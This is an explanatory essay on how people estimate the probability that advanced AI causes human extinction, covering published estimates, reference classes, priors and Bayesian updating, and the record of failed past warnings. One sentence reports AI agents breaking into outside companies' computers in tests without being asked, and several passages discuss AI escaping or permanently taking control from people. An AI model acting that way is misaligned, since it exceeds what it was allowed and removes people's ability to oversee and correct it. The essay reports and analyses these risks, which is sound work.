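# Estimating the risk of advanced AI from the history of technology and from prior beliefs

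## What is being estimated, and the terms needed

Researchers, company executives and forecasters have tried to estimate the probability that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. No society has yet had AI that outperforms people at most tasks, so there is no record of how often such AI leads to disaster. Forecasters and others who estimate the risk therefore rely on comparisons with earlier technologies and other past cases, and on what they believed before they looked at those cases. People in the industry call the result p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The term doesn't specify what counts as doom, by what date it would happen, or what would cause it.

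The track-record argument holds that AI will probably prove survivable because earlier feared technologies did. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), the optimists' examples are nuclear power, the population explosion, computer hackers and the Y2K bug (a date-handling fault that threatened to disable computers on 1 January 2000). On this account, doomsday did not follow because people, governments and companies adjusted and fixed problems as they emerged. The argument against relying on this record is that none of those technologies could outthink its makers. "We've never created beings that may soon be smarter than us," Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC, as quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Both sides' observations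 can be true. They disagree about how much weight the survival of nuclear power and Y2K should carry in predicting the risk from a machine that might plan around the people trying to repair it.

### How far apart the estimates are

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems act as people intend, wrote that AI could kill all humans and estimated the probability: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." The post was a reply to a colleague's public resignation over safety, and Axios quoted it in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). MyJoyOnline reported that Hubinger was worried about later systems that could improve themselves, and called the risk from current models "low".

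Other estimates are much higher. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, gives more than 50% for the same outcome over the same ten years, according to Life.ru's *Шансы пережить эпоху ИИ — меньше 50%?*, a Russian summary of a Business Insider report. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that a 30% chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme position in some circles.

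Organised forecasting produces lower estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports an expert panel's estimates, from May and June 2026, of the chance that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The economist Tim Harford, in a Financial Times column of September 2026, cites a project that uses AI systems to make forecasts. Such systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, though nobody yet knows how well they do on unusual ones.

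| Estimate | Outcome | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Extinction from AI | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Soares | Extinction from AI | Ten years | Over 50% |
| Median expert, if AI progress is slow | AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.08%; 1%; 2% |
| Median expert, if AI progress is rapid | The same | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 1%; 5%; 10% |
| AI forecasters | AI kills about a billion people | 2030; 2050 | Under 0.5%; under 5% |

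Some of this spread is disagreement that clearer definitions would not remove. Extinction would include the deaths of a billion people, so anyone who gives 30% to extinction within five years must give at least 30% to a billion deaths in that time. The AI forecasters give that less than 0.5% over roughly the same period, which is at least 60 times lower.

Other estimates differ because they measure different things. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so a lasting loss of control to AI would count even if most people lived on. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board that September, expects people would "permanently lose control" of superintelligence built without better safeguards, and says that most people "could die" if that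 happened. His warning is about an existential catastrophe that may or may not end in extinction, but Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) combines it with Hinton's 10% for extinction under a single headline. Someone who gives 20% to a permanent loss of control, and thinks half of such cases would leave nobody alive, can honestly answer "10%" or "20%", depending on whether the question is about extinction or loss of control.

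Lists of p(doom) values tend to obscure differences in what people were estimating. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction and lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at 10–25%. But Axios reported Amodei's 25% as the chance that things go "really, really badly", which could mean something well short of extinction.

The panel's threshold of 10% of people killed defines yet another outcome, since humanity could recover from such a loss, or could permanently lose control without anyone dying. Rose Hadshar reports that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts) gave 2.13% to an AI catastrophe of that size by 2100 and 0.38% to extinction from AI, while experts gave 12% and 3%. Each group's estimate for catastrophe was between four and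 six times its estimate for extinction. In IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophe by 2030, but under a looser definition that includes a loss of over US$100 billion even if nobody dies.

The deadline attached to a risk estimate can change when others repeat it. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", but the Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) moved the deadline up to 2030, and Shendruk also describes the figure as a risk by 2030. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would come to about 4% over the first four. Hubinger's worry concerns systems that do not exist yet, so the risk in those early years may well be lower.

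Estimates also depend on the cause named in the question. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. The typical respondent gave 5% to AI advances causing extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question named loss of control as the cause. For any one person, the narrower event cannot be more likely, so the answers suggest how much wording alone can change an estimate. The conditions assumed also matter. The expert panel's estimates for 2100 were 2% if AI stays a capable assistant and 10% if it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. Someone who thought those two scenarios equally likely, and ignored everything between them, would estimate 6%.

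### Reference classes, priors and odds

Suppose a town is building a library, and the council wants to know whether it will open more than six months late. The town has completed 30 public buildings before, and 18 of them opened that late. The 30 buildings are the reference class, the set of past cases someone compares with a new case to estimate how likely an outcome is. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred, here 18 out of 30, or 60%.

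The council could narrow the class to libraries. If five of the 30 buildings were libraries and two of those ran late, the base rate falls to 40%, but it rests on only five cases. No rule determines which class is correct, and people disagree about what to compare AI with.

Starting from the 60% is taking the outside view, which means forecasting from the results of similar past cases. The inside view works from the details of the case at hand. For example, the site manager might split the job into six stages, give each a 95% chance of finishing on time, and multiply to get 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74, or a 26% chance of delay. *Inside vs. outside view*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines the terms this way and notes that people also use them for other contrasts, such as private reasoning against deference to others' opinions. The manager knows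 things about this library that past records don't contain, but the manager's plan doesn't account for surprises such as a supplier going bankrupt. The past records include the delays that such surprises caused.

Suppose the council adopts 60% as its prior for lateness, the probability it holds before some piece of evidence arrives. The builders then finish the foundations on schedule. The records show that this happened in 6 of the 18 late projects (one third) and 8 of the 12 punctual ones (two thirds), so it is half as probable if the library will be late as if it will be punctual. This ratio, 1/2, is the Bayes factor for lateness, the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the rival. To update its prior, the council multiplies the odds of lateness by the Bayes factor. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability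 that it does not.

- Prior odds of delay: 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5
- Posterior odds: 1.5 × 1/2 = 0.75
- Posterior probability: 0.75 / (1 + 0.75) ≈ 43%

The posterior is the council's probability after taking the evidence into account. A direct count confirms its value, since 6 of the 14 buildings with punctual foundations opened late. A Bayes factor of 1 leaves the probability unchanged. For example, if the town always puts up the site's notice board on time, a punctual notice board is no evidence of whether the building will open late.

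Another councillor, after long experience of such projects, might start at 90%. The evidence from the foundations lowers that councillor's odds of delay from 9 to 4.5, which is still an 82% chance. The council and the councillor still disagree after applying the same factor to the same evidence. The same arithmetic applies to AI. Raising a person's estimate of the risk from 1% to 10% takes evidence with a Bayes factor of 11, and raising it from 10% to 50% takes a further factor of 9.

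Priors of this kind appear in the public debate. Broad and Metz (2026), in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process*, write that many AI executives and researchers held their dire beliefs before the technology began to show its power. This is a limited criticism, because everyone who updates on evidence starts with a prior, including those who ten years ago found it absurd that AI could end humanity. A fair test for either camp is whether its members have since changed their views as much as the evidence warrants.

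### Frequency and degree of belief

Probability can mean a frequency or a degree of belief. The 18 late buildings out of 30 are a frequency, which anyone can check by counting. A 60% chance that this particular library will open late is a degree of belief, because the library will open only once, either late or on time. The frequency is a good guide to the belief only to the extent that the library resembles those 30 buildings.

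Shendruk contrasts p(doom), "a hunch with a percent sign", with the odds of dying in a plane crash, which rest on more than a century of aviation records, and with a rain forecast, which rests on physics and long-run data. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) make a more careful case in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic by induction from past cases, by deduction from a trusted model, or by offering a subjective estimate. An insurer uses induction when it prices a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. The risk of an asteroid impact can be estimated by combining induction and deduction, because the system is purely physical. Narayanan and Kapoor find no adequate reference class or theory for extinction from AI, which leaves subjective estimates, and they think those are too unreliable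 to guide policy. They concede that uniqueness is a matter of degree.

This is a good argument against treating 10% as a measurement, but a weaker one against having a degree of belief, because people who decline to give a number still act on some view of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that governments do not worry much about alien invasion. That is surely reasonable, and it reflects a low probability that does not come from counting past cases. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, quoted by The Irish Times, says that predictions of AI doom are "all over the place because we are clueless". But she also says that the superforecasters are probably nearer the truth than their gloomier rivals, which is itself the kind of judgement she criticises.

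As of December 2026, AI agents negotiate contracts, solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades and, in tests, have broken into outside companies' computers without being asked. But no society has yet lived with AI that is more capable than people at most tasks, so there are no outcomes of such AI to count.

One degree of belief can still be better than another. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasters, asks that a forecast name an objective outcome and a deadline, so that others can score it. Over many such forecasts, events that a good forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten. Harford notes that setting a deadline and waiting is not a satisfactory way to test forecasts of extinction. Even survival would reveal little about which forecast was better. If one person gives extinction within ten years a 10% chance and another gives it 1%,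 their probabilities of survival are 0.90 and 0.99. Surviving the ten years would therefore favour the lower estimate by a Bayes factor of only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1.

### From the record to a probability

Estimating the risk of advanced AI from the history of technology takes several steps, and people who agree on the facts can disagree at any of them. They first have to choose the comparison cases, which might be all inventions, only weapons, or only transformative technologies, meaning those that change society on the scale of farming or the Industrial Revolution. They then have to judge what harm each technology did, and whether the people who warned about it were wrong or prompted fixes that later made them look wrong.

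A record without disasters does not by itself give the probability of one. If none of the town's 30 buildings has ever collapsed, the base rate of collapse is zero, but an insurer would still charge to cover the library because it could collapse. A record of extinction is harder to interpret than a record of building collapses because only survivors can inspect it. Some estimators compare AI with things other than technologies, such as new species, organisations or faulty products, and anyone who uses several reference classes has to decide how to pool them.

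According to a separate argument, decentralised societies are hard to destroy because many independent parts would have to fail. The strength of this argument depends on whether one shared cause could make them all fail together. We then multiply a prior by whatever evidence remains after these steps, and where the evidence is thin, the answer depends mostly on the prior. Researchers have also brought together forecasters who disagree about AI to look for cruxes, the questions whose answers would change a person's estimate.

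## Choosing which past cases to compare AI with

The council planning a library had two base rates for lateness, 60% from the town's public buildings and 40% from its libraries. Philosophers call the problem of choosing between such rates the reference class problem. The council's version is mild because every library is also a public building, so the only question is whether five libraries are a large enough sample. The problem is harder when a case belongs to two classes, A and B, and neither contains the other. The outcome X then has one frequency among members of A, written P(X | A), and another among members of B, P(X | B). Both frequencies can be correct, and the data don't determine which is the probability for the case at hand.

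The logician John Venn pointed out in 1876 that anything has an indefinite number of properties, and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. His example was estimating the chance that John Smith, a consumptive Englishman of fifty, would live to sixty-one. Records of consumptives would give a much lower chance than records of Englishmen of fifty. In the twentieth century the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This rule is still widely accepted, according to *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem* (Thorn, 2019). If there are reliable records of consumptive Englishmen of fifty, the rule gives a single probability for Smith.

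The rule fails when the narrowest class is empty or has one member. Roth and Tolbert (2025) retell a puzzle in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* about a rodeo with 1,000 people in the stands, only 10 of whom paid. Nine of the ten former Boy Scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former Scout present. The probability that he sneaked in is 99% if he is classed as an attendee, 10% as a former Scout and 33% as a Canadian. The narrowest class contains only Alfred, so there are no statistics from which to estimate whether he paid.

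Counting solves the puzzle with these figures. Nine paying Scouts and two paying Canadians would make eleven payers if they were all different people. Only ten people paid, so someone is in both groups, and only Alfred could be. If eleven people had paid, the puzzle would remain unsolved, because Alfred might be both the one Scout and the one Canadian who sneaked in.

When a case belongs to two classes with different histories and there are no statistics on their overlap, Reichenbach advised drawing no conclusion and collecting those statistics. Thorn argues that this is too strict, because a useful conclusion is often possible without them. Reichenbach's advice doesn't help with advanced AI, which belongs both to the class of inventions and to the class of agents that outthink the beings around them. Those classes have very different histories, and AI is the only member of both, so the statistics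 could only come from the event that people want to predict.

### Whether degrees of belief avoid the problem

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that this problem affects other accounts of probability, not just the one that defines it as a frequency. On the classical account, a probability is a share of equally possible cases, and the share depends on how one divides up the cases. On the logical account, it is the support that some evidence gives to a claim, so it changes with the evidence one includes. On the propensity account, it is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result, and people can describe the same set-up in more or less detail. A subjective account that demands only consistent beliefs avoids the problem, since it lets Alfred's probability be anything from 0 to 1, but Hájek objects that this account leaves it unclear why anyone should act on the number.

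Hájek thinks part of the problem has an answer. If every probability is a probability given some condition, then there is one chance that Alfred paid given that he was a Scout, another given that he is Canadian, and so on, but no single true chance. Hájek concedes that someone deciding whether to throw Alfred out still needs to know which of these chances to act on.

A Bayesian, meaning someone who holds degrees of belief and updates them with Bayes factors, might reply that one should use every fact at once and never choose a class. Suppose eleven people paid. The probability that Alfred was among them then depends on a further assumption:

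- If nationality makes no difference among Scouts, it is 9/10, or 90%.
- If having been a Scout makes no difference among Canadians, it is 2/3, or 67%.
- If the two traits are independent, both among payers and among non-payers, the prior odds are 11/989. The Bayes factor for being a Scout is (9/11)/(1/989) ≈ 809, and for being Canadian (2/11)/(1/989) ≈ 180. The posterior odds come to about 1,618, which is a probability of 99.9%.

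All three calculations obey the rules of probability. They make different assumptions about how the two groups overlap, and nobody has data on the overlap. The Bayesian has turned the choice of a class into the choice of a prior. This is some progress, because the assumption is now explicit and others can dispute it. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, reaches a similar conclusion about medicine. Another philosopher had proposed that doctors treat a patient's probabilities as degrees of belief. Devanesan answers that doctors would still face the real difficulty of deciding which objective considerations should count.

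Repeated cases help resolve disagreements between predictions. Suppose two statistical models disagree about which of a hospital's patients will be readmitted. Roth and Tolbert suggest taking the patients for whom the first model gives a clearly higher risk than the second, and counting how many are readmitted. At least one model must have been wrong about that group on average, and its makers can correct it. After enough rounds, no two models tested this way can still disagree by much about a large share of patients. The method needs many cases, so it does not work for a single patient and will not work for the arrival of AI that outperforms people, which happens once.

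### Where the outside view has worked

Base rates have nonetheless shown many confident planners to be wrong, and the best-known case is a textbook project. In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team in Israel to write a school course on judgement and decision making. Kahneman recounts in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that, after about a year of weekly meetings, he asked each member to write down privately how much longer the draft would take. The guesses ran from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox thought that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. He also judged their team to be slightly below average, though his own written guess had been as optimistic as everyone else's.

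The team finished eight years later, by which time the education ministry had lost interest. Kahneman calls the close match between Fox's range and the result a fluke, and does not offer it as evidence for the method. The statistics came from one person's memory, and nobody wrote down how many teams Fox had in mind. The episode is better evidence that a person can know the relevant history and still ignore it when forecasting. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) claimed more generally, in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, that decision makers tend to treat their problems as unique and neglect the statistics of the past.

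Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, examined 62 rail schemes comparable to one that an investor was considering. Forecasters had significantly overestimated demand in 53 of them, or 85%, according to strategy+business' *Looking Outside*. An investor who knew nothing else about a new line would therefore have good reason to distrust its passenger forecast. Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management* reports that the American Planning Association endorsed forecasting from reference classes in 2005.

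Laboratory results are similar. In one experiment, people who wrote detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only named a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students who expected to hand in essays ten days early finished one day early. When asked about their previous essays, they said they usually finished one day before the deadline, which would have been a more accurate forecast.

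### Reference class tennis

Both experiments appear in an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity and who thinks the experiments prove much less than people suppose. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), he compares a student's next essay to another ball drawn from a barrel that has already yielded many similar ones. He argues that we can rely on past cases and ignore further argument only if the new case differs from the old ones no more than they differ from one another. He had been stricter on a mailing list in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), where he required data close to "independent and identically distributed", meaning that each case comes from the same process and none affects the others. The economist Robin Hanson objected that the article they were discussing did not require this.

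Hanson had a point. The 85% is worth knowing even though rail lines differ in country, decade and length, and the next one may be odd in a way that none of the 62 was. Yudkowsky's condition is too strict for deciding whether to use past cases at all, but it makes more sense for deciding when to refuse to hear further argument, which is how the essay mostly uses it.

The essay responded to a dispute about AI. One contributor to LessWrong, the discussion site where the essay appeared, had classed belief in an AI-driven transformation with other beliefs that a new world is coming, and put the success rate of such beliefs at 0%. Hanson preferred a class of four past jumps in growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Farming populations doubled about every 860 years, and the modern economy doubles about every 15. Hanson extrapolated from the sizes of the past jumps to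 a future economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky offered a third class, made up of the origin of life and the moment when human design began to supplement evolution. Anyone forecasting from those two events would expect a break with everything that came before.

Comparing AI with farming leads to a forecast of very rapid growth, comparing it with the origin of life leads to one of complete upheaval, and comparing it with failed predictions of apocalypse leads to one of no change. Yudkowsky calls arguments between people who favour different reference classes "reference class tennis". Each person treats citing their favourite class as settling the argument, although AI resembles the members of any of these classes less than those members resemble one another. Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that AI always belonged in the class that fits the outcome.

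In the comments Hanson denied having tried to end the argument, and Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson usually did not. Hanson also proposed a more useful way to continue it, which was to treat inside and outside views as lying on a continuum and ask how well grounded a forecaster's categories are. Yudkowsky's reasoning relied on the categories "intelligence" and "self-improving", so Hanson asked what they leave out and how earlier predictions based on them had turned out. This was a fair demand, because Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes and settle for vague predictions, and nobody had measured how often such predictions come true.

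### What forecasting tournaments can settle

Forecasters on other subjects also have to choose between rival reference classes. For example, a forecaster asked whether Bashar al-Assad would lose the Syrian presidency by the end of 2016 could have looked at rulers in civil wars, rulers with a foreign army on their side, or Assad's previous five years in office. People have still benefited from learning to use base rates, so this freedom of choice does not make base rates worthless.

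The evidence comes from forecasting tournaments that the research arm of the US intelligence community ran between 2011 and 2015. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, describe the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which collected over a million forecasts about more than 500 events. The project trained forecasters to consider several reference classes before turning to the details of a question. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that the training, which took less than an hour, improved accuracy by 6 to 11% over a control group. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so a lower score is better.

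The training also taught people to average estimates and to watch for overconfidence, so the result can't be credited to base rates alone. But it is still evidence against the idea that a choice among many reference classes must be arbitrary, since ordinary people can apparently choose well enough for the exercise to be useful.

Forecasters could learn which classes of past cases to use when questions had early answers. A forecaster who relied on a silly class got a bad score and could try another, and the organisers could pick out the best performers each year. Nobody has been scored in this way on their choice of class for human extinction. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) wrote, in reply to a critic, that their programme was designed to help intelligence analysts, which required questions that resolve quickly, and that it was never meant to measure the chances of extreme events.

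### Practices that share a name

By 2021, people who worried about AI were using "outside view" to mean much more than counting past cases. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo listed these uses in *Taboo "Outside View"*, an essay published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group.

| Practice | What the forecaster does |
|---|---|
| Reference class forecasting | Counts how often an outcome followed in similar cases |
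| Trend extrapolation | Extends a past curve, such as the growth of world output |
| Combining several methods | Averages their results, with weights chosen by intuition |
| Bias correction | Moves an estimate to offset a suspected bias |
| Deference to the many | Adopts the view of a market, a survey or conventional opinion |
| Anti-weirdness heuristic | Doubts a claim because it sounds like science fiction |
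| Appeal to priors | Starts from a low probability, sometimes on intuition alone |

Kokotajlo's list for "inside view" is just as mixed. It includes detailed causal models, expertise in a subject, vivid imagining and deference to a few trusted people. Researcher Ajeya Cotra's well-known model of when transformative AI will arrive is on both lists.

Kokotajlo thinks each of these methods is useful in some situations. Experiments and forecasting tournaments support counting similar cases, but Kokotajlo objects that people then claim the same support for the other methods in the table. Kokotajlo guesses that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involve a reference class, and recommends dropping the term and naming the specific method instead.

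Some readers thought this went too far. One replied that most of the practices are statistical reasoning of a sort, since a person who dismisses a weird claim puts it in the class of weird claims, most of which are false. But hardly anyone who does this has counted how many weird claims came true, or decided in advance what makes a claim weird. Yudkowsky worried that people would obey the advice and simply call everything "reference class forecasting".

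These distinctions matter for estimates of p(doom). A person who says that catastrophe is unlikely "on the outside view" may mean that humanity survived earlier technologies, that past predictions of doom have usually been wrong, or that superforecasters give low probabilities. Evidence against the first of these claims need not weaken the others, so a critic needs to know which one the person means.

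### Whether AI extinction has any reference class

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any class of past cases can support a probability of extinction from AI. They rank events by how reliably past frequencies predict them. Past frequencies are a very reliable guide to coin tosses. They are less reliable for car accidents, where the choice of data might shift an estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. They are less reliable still for political events, and even less so for extinction from AI.

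The hardest cases that Tetlock defends are political. In 2015 no country had ever left the eurozone, so a Greek exit looked unprecedented. Tetlock argued that forecasters could still treat it as a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an international agreement or, more narrowly, a forced change of currency. He has not been entirely consistent about this. Mellers and colleagues, including Tetlock, write that some important risks have no reference class and require stated beliefs instead, and they give a Greek exit as an example.

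Narayanan and Kapoor accept that classes of past cases can be useful for politics. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

They are probably right about those two uncertainties. But a catastrophe would also require more ordinary events, such as companies releasing a product that their own staff think unsafe, or regulators acting too late, and both have happened many times. Suppose we could estimate from good records that the chance of such a release is between 60% and 70%, while the chance that a released system then escapes control could be anywhere from 1% to 50%. The combined probability would range from 0.6% to 35%. The records make the first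 estimate more precise, but the combined estimate is still almost as uncertain as the second. This conclusion is more modest than Tetlock's example suggests, though it gives past cases more of a role than Narayanan and Kapoor do.

### Four tests of a reference class

A forecaster can test a proposed class of past cases before relying on it. One test is whether the causes of the past outcomes are also present in the new case. Illness and slow officials delayed Kahneman's team, for example, and presumably the other teams too. Another test is whether the class has enough separate cases to give a stable rate. If one case in three ended badly, a fourth will move the rate from 33% to either 25% or 50%.

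A forecaster who already knows how every case ended can define the class to get the answer they want. Two safeguards are writing down the rule for membership before looking at the outcomes and having experts rate how closely each past case resembles the new one. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* reports that a structured procedure with such ratings raised accuracy from 32% to 46% in predicting decisions in eight conflicts.

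The remaining test is success on held-out cases. The forecaster sets one past case aside, predicts it from the others, and repeats this for each case in turn. The town's five libraries, two of which opened late, show how it works. Predicting each library from the other four means giving 25% to the late ones and 50% to the punctual ones, for an average squared error of about 0.38. Predicting each from the town's other 29 public buildings gives an error of about 0.30. The broader class does better here, even though it contains schools and fire stations. (Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so nobody should read much into five libraries.)

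Optimists about AI usually compare it with major inventions. This class is large, and some of the causes carry over to AI, since people rush every invention into use for profit and repair faults as they find them. But no earlier invention could work out what its repairers were planning, which is the difference that worries Hinton. Anyone who chooses this class also already knows that humanity has survived so far. The held-out test doesn't help either. A forecaster could set aside the atomic bomb and predict from earlier inventions that humanity will survive it, and would have been right so far, but the same prediction would have been right for every other invention. Forecasters could learn more by predicting an outcome that varies, such as the number of deaths in an invention's first fifty years or the time before effective regulation.

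Rivalry between states, secrecy and deliberate attack contribute to the risks from both weapons of mass destruction and the misuse of AI. The comparison is little help with loss of control, because weapons can't make plans of their own. There are three types of these weapons, nuclear, chemical and biological, and one type is a poor guide to another. Armies used poison gas on a huge scale in the First World War, so a forecaster reasoning from gas would have expected nuclear weapons to become routine in major wars, but no state has used one in war since 1945. Counting each armed country in each year as a separate case produces hundreds of cases, but they are far from independent because the same treaties and standoffs affect all of them.

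The arrival of a more capable species is the past case most like the feared one, in which an agent can outthink the others around it. If "capable" means generally intelligent, the class contains only modern humans and perhaps a few of their extinct relatives. Adding rats, cats and other successful invaders makes the class larger, but people tend to call an invader more capable because it won, which makes the definition depend on the result. A measure fixed in advance, such as brain size, would avoid that problem, but it would not rank modern humans above the Neanderthals they replaced, whose brains were about as large. AI companies also try to design their systems and test them before people have to live alongside them, which no species has done with its successor.

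## The record of past technologies and of past warnings

Optimists who compare AI with earlier inventions draw on the record of what technologies did, which helps to show how dangerous inventions are, and the record of what people predicted, which helps to show how far to trust a warning. They often treat the two records as one, but a technology's effects can differ from what people predicted. Few people worried about tobacco until it had killed a great many smokers, whereas kings worried about coffee, which turned out to be safe.

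PJ Media's *Free AI* (2026), a column against slowing AI down, mixes the record of past technologies with the record of past warnings. It quotes Adam Thierer, a writer on technology policy, who says history shows that technology has been "a friend of humanity". It also points out that predictions of mass unemployment from automation have repeatedly failed, which is a claim about forecasters, not inventions. A reader could accept that those forecasters were wrong and still think that a few inventions came close to causing disaster.

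### The sceptics' list of failed warnings

Sceptics cite many failed warnings. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) responds to the estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade by listing eminent people of the last century who expected catastrophe. Ben Landau-Taylor gives a longer history in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026), and *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds failed forecasts of famine to the list.

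| Year | Who warned | What they predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | Stanley Baldwin, former British prime minister | The next war would wipe out European civilisation | War killed about 7% of Europeans; civilisation survived |
| 1950 | Leo Szilard, nuclear physicist | "Cobalt bombs" could spread lethal radiation for years | Nobody built one |
| 1964 | *The New Republic*, a magazine | An age of famine | Food became more abundant |
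| 1968 | Paul Ehrlich, zoologist | Mass starvation and collapse in the 1970s | Food became more abundant |
| 1972 | *The Limits to Growth*, a book | Exhausted resources and ruinous pollution | Resources became more abundant; governments required cleaner industry |
| 1979 | Hans Morgenthau, political scientist | A nuclear world war that nothing could prevent | No such war |
| 1982 | Jonathan Schell, in *The Fate of the Earth* | Humanity must soon give up nuclear weapons or perish | It has done neither |

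Landau-Taylor finds no popular fear of this kind before the First World War. Victorian intellectuals asked what would happen when the coal ran out, but hardly anyone else worried about it. Landau-Taylor argues that the fears since then have followed a pattern. Thinkers describe a harm that would follow if some trend continued to its extreme, and they are usually right about that. The mistake, in Landau-Taylor's view, comes when some of them go from saying the harm is possible in principle to suggesting, on much weaker grounds, that it could happen within a decade or two. Activists and novelists then spread the story without the caveats, and the public loses interest after waiting twenty or thirty years.

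Mueller remarks that if humanity is still here in ten years, people who gave extinction a 10% chance can say they were 90% right. It is fair to complain that such forecasts are hard to prove wrong, but this does not show that 10% is too high.

Few of the people in the table predicted extinction. Schell did, as one of two possible outcomes, and Szilard's cobalt bombs prompted widespread fear that a war would kill all life. H. G. Wells, whom Mueller also quotes, wrote soon after the Second World War that the end of "everything we call life" was close. But Baldwin feared for European civilisation, Morgenthau expected a war, and Ehrlich expected famine and social collapse. Their failed predictions are some evidence that public figures exaggerate, but weaker evidence about predictions of extinction, because the table includes so few of them.

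The predictions also failed in different ways. Baldwin predicted what would happen in the next war, so the Second World War tested his claim. Mueller connects Baldwin's words with the poison gas of the First World War and notes that armies almost never used gas in the Second, which makes the warning look baseless. But the longer extract in Palladium shows that Baldwin was talking about aircraft. Bombers later burned large parts of London, Dresden and Tokyo. Landau-Taylor credits those who predicted air war with foreseeing this, but adds that they greatly overestimated its strategic effects.

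Morgenthau was wrong about the subject on which he was an authority. Szilard's warning, by contrast, has not been tested, because nobody has built the weapon he described. Landau-Taylor therefore argues from physics that weather would spread the fallout too unevenly to cover the globe. Forecasts of nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, are also untested, because they concern a war that has not happened. Landau-Taylor cites indirect evidence against them, including smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 that dispersed faster than the models predicted. *The Limits to Growth* predicted that growth would reach its limits within a hundred years, by 2072, so that deadline has not yet passed.

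In *Memetic Judo #1*, an essay defending people who worry about AI, Will Petillo counts only warnings that a large share of the relevant experts supported. Petillo lists four from memory, classing overpopulation as a false alarm and the ozone hole, climate change and nuclear war as real dangers that people have averted, at least in part or so far. Four cases would be too few for a stable rate even if everyone agreed about them, and sceptics dispute, among other things, whether disaster would have come without efforts to prevent it.

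### Whether the failures are a fair sample

In 2024 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied to the argument that AI will be fine because coffee once frightened the authorities and turned out to be fine. Alexander compares this to reasoning that AI must be a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish. One false alarm shows only that false alarms occur, which everyone knew. It would be slightly stronger evidence if someone had drawn it at random from all past warnings, but people who cite coffee went looking for a false alarm. Someone looking for the opposite could cite tobacco, leaded petrol and the opioid OxyContin, which people worried about too little. To use the false alarms as a rule of thumb, a sceptic would have to show that needless panic is more common than complacency.

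Alexander concedes that an argument for worrying about AI has the same flaw. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Szilard worked out how to make one. Experts who call superintelligent AI impossible could be making the same mistake, but one such story hardly raises the probability that they are.

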